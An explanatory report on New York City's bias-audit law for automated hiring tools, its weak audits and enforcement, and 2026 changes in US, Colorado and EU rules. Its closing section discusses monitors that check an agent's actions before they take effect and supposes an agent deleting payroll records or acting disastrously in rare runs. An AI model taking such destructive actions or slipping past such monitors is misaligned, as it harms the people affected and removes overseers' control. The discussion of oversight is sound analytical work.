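Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit reports selection rates by race, sex and combinations of the two. If the tool scores candidates, the audit reports the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' rates.

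For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other 373 may not have broken the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to decide whether they are covered. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

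The audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected came from 31 organisations and covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. Of these audits, 53 per cent reported at least one ratio below 0.8, and none of these low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. This doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate, because an audit that compares many combinations of race and sex has many chances to find a low ratio, especially in small groups. The law requires auditors to divide by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54 per cent of the audits contained one that was.

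Some of the audits could not have detected bias in any tool. The law permits invented test data when an employer has too few real records. One auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Employers may also pool their data with that of other users of the same tool, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions.

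Even with good data, the median can be the wrong place to measure. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above it, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of candidates, and 12 per cent of the men but 8 per cent of the women reach that level, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.67.

New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75 per cent never reached the department responsible for the law.

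The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department fully accepted 10 of 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so may gain from stricter enforcement.

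New York's experience is weak evidence against outcome audits in general, because the city's law lets employers decide whether they need an audit and allows audits to use data that make them meaningless. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit audits to a public archive, keep old versions available and identify the exact version of the tool. These changes would make audits easier to find and compare, but regulators would still need staff who can recognise a bad audit.

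### Legal duties in late 2026

US federal agencies are withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement, which relies on evidence of unequal results. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on unequal results in hiring, which contain the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the civil rights statute. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts and take effect in January 2027.

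The statute still applies after the guidelines are withdrawn. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), by the employment law firm Constangy, advises employers to keep monitoring their results because they can still be held liable. Lenders are in a similar position. The CFPB's rule removing the effects test came into force on July 21, 2026, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that the Fair Housing Act still exposes mortgage lenders to claims based on effects, and that state laws are unchanged.

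Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took full effect, and the new version drops the requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, such as one on a job or loan. After an unfavourable decision, the company has 30 days to describe the system's role, and the person can request a human review. These duties start on January 1, 2027, although a lawsuit by xAI could delay them. The law now requires explanations of individual decisions rather than assessments of the system, and an explanation can leave out the factor that led to the decision.

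The European Union's *Digital Omnibus* postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it did so because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

### Acting on a single case

An audit of past decisions measures harm that has already happened. By the time a company has decided the 855 applications per group needed to detect a 6-point gap, about 51 people in the disadvantaged group have lost an interview they would otherwise have got. Running a paired test before the company uses the system can prevent much of this harm, but only for the features the test varies.

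A filter can block a dangerous answer the first time a model writes one, before there is enough data for a statistical audit. A similar check on an agent's commands can stop it from deleting payroll records, whereas an audit can detect the deletion only afterward.

The limits of outcome audits matter most for rare, severe failures. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 runs, and a company runs it a million times. An audit of 3,000 runs beforehand would probably find nothing wrong. A monitor that checks every action before it takes effect, with 90 per cent recall and a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, would stop about 90 of the 100 disasters and interrupt about 1,000 harmless runs.
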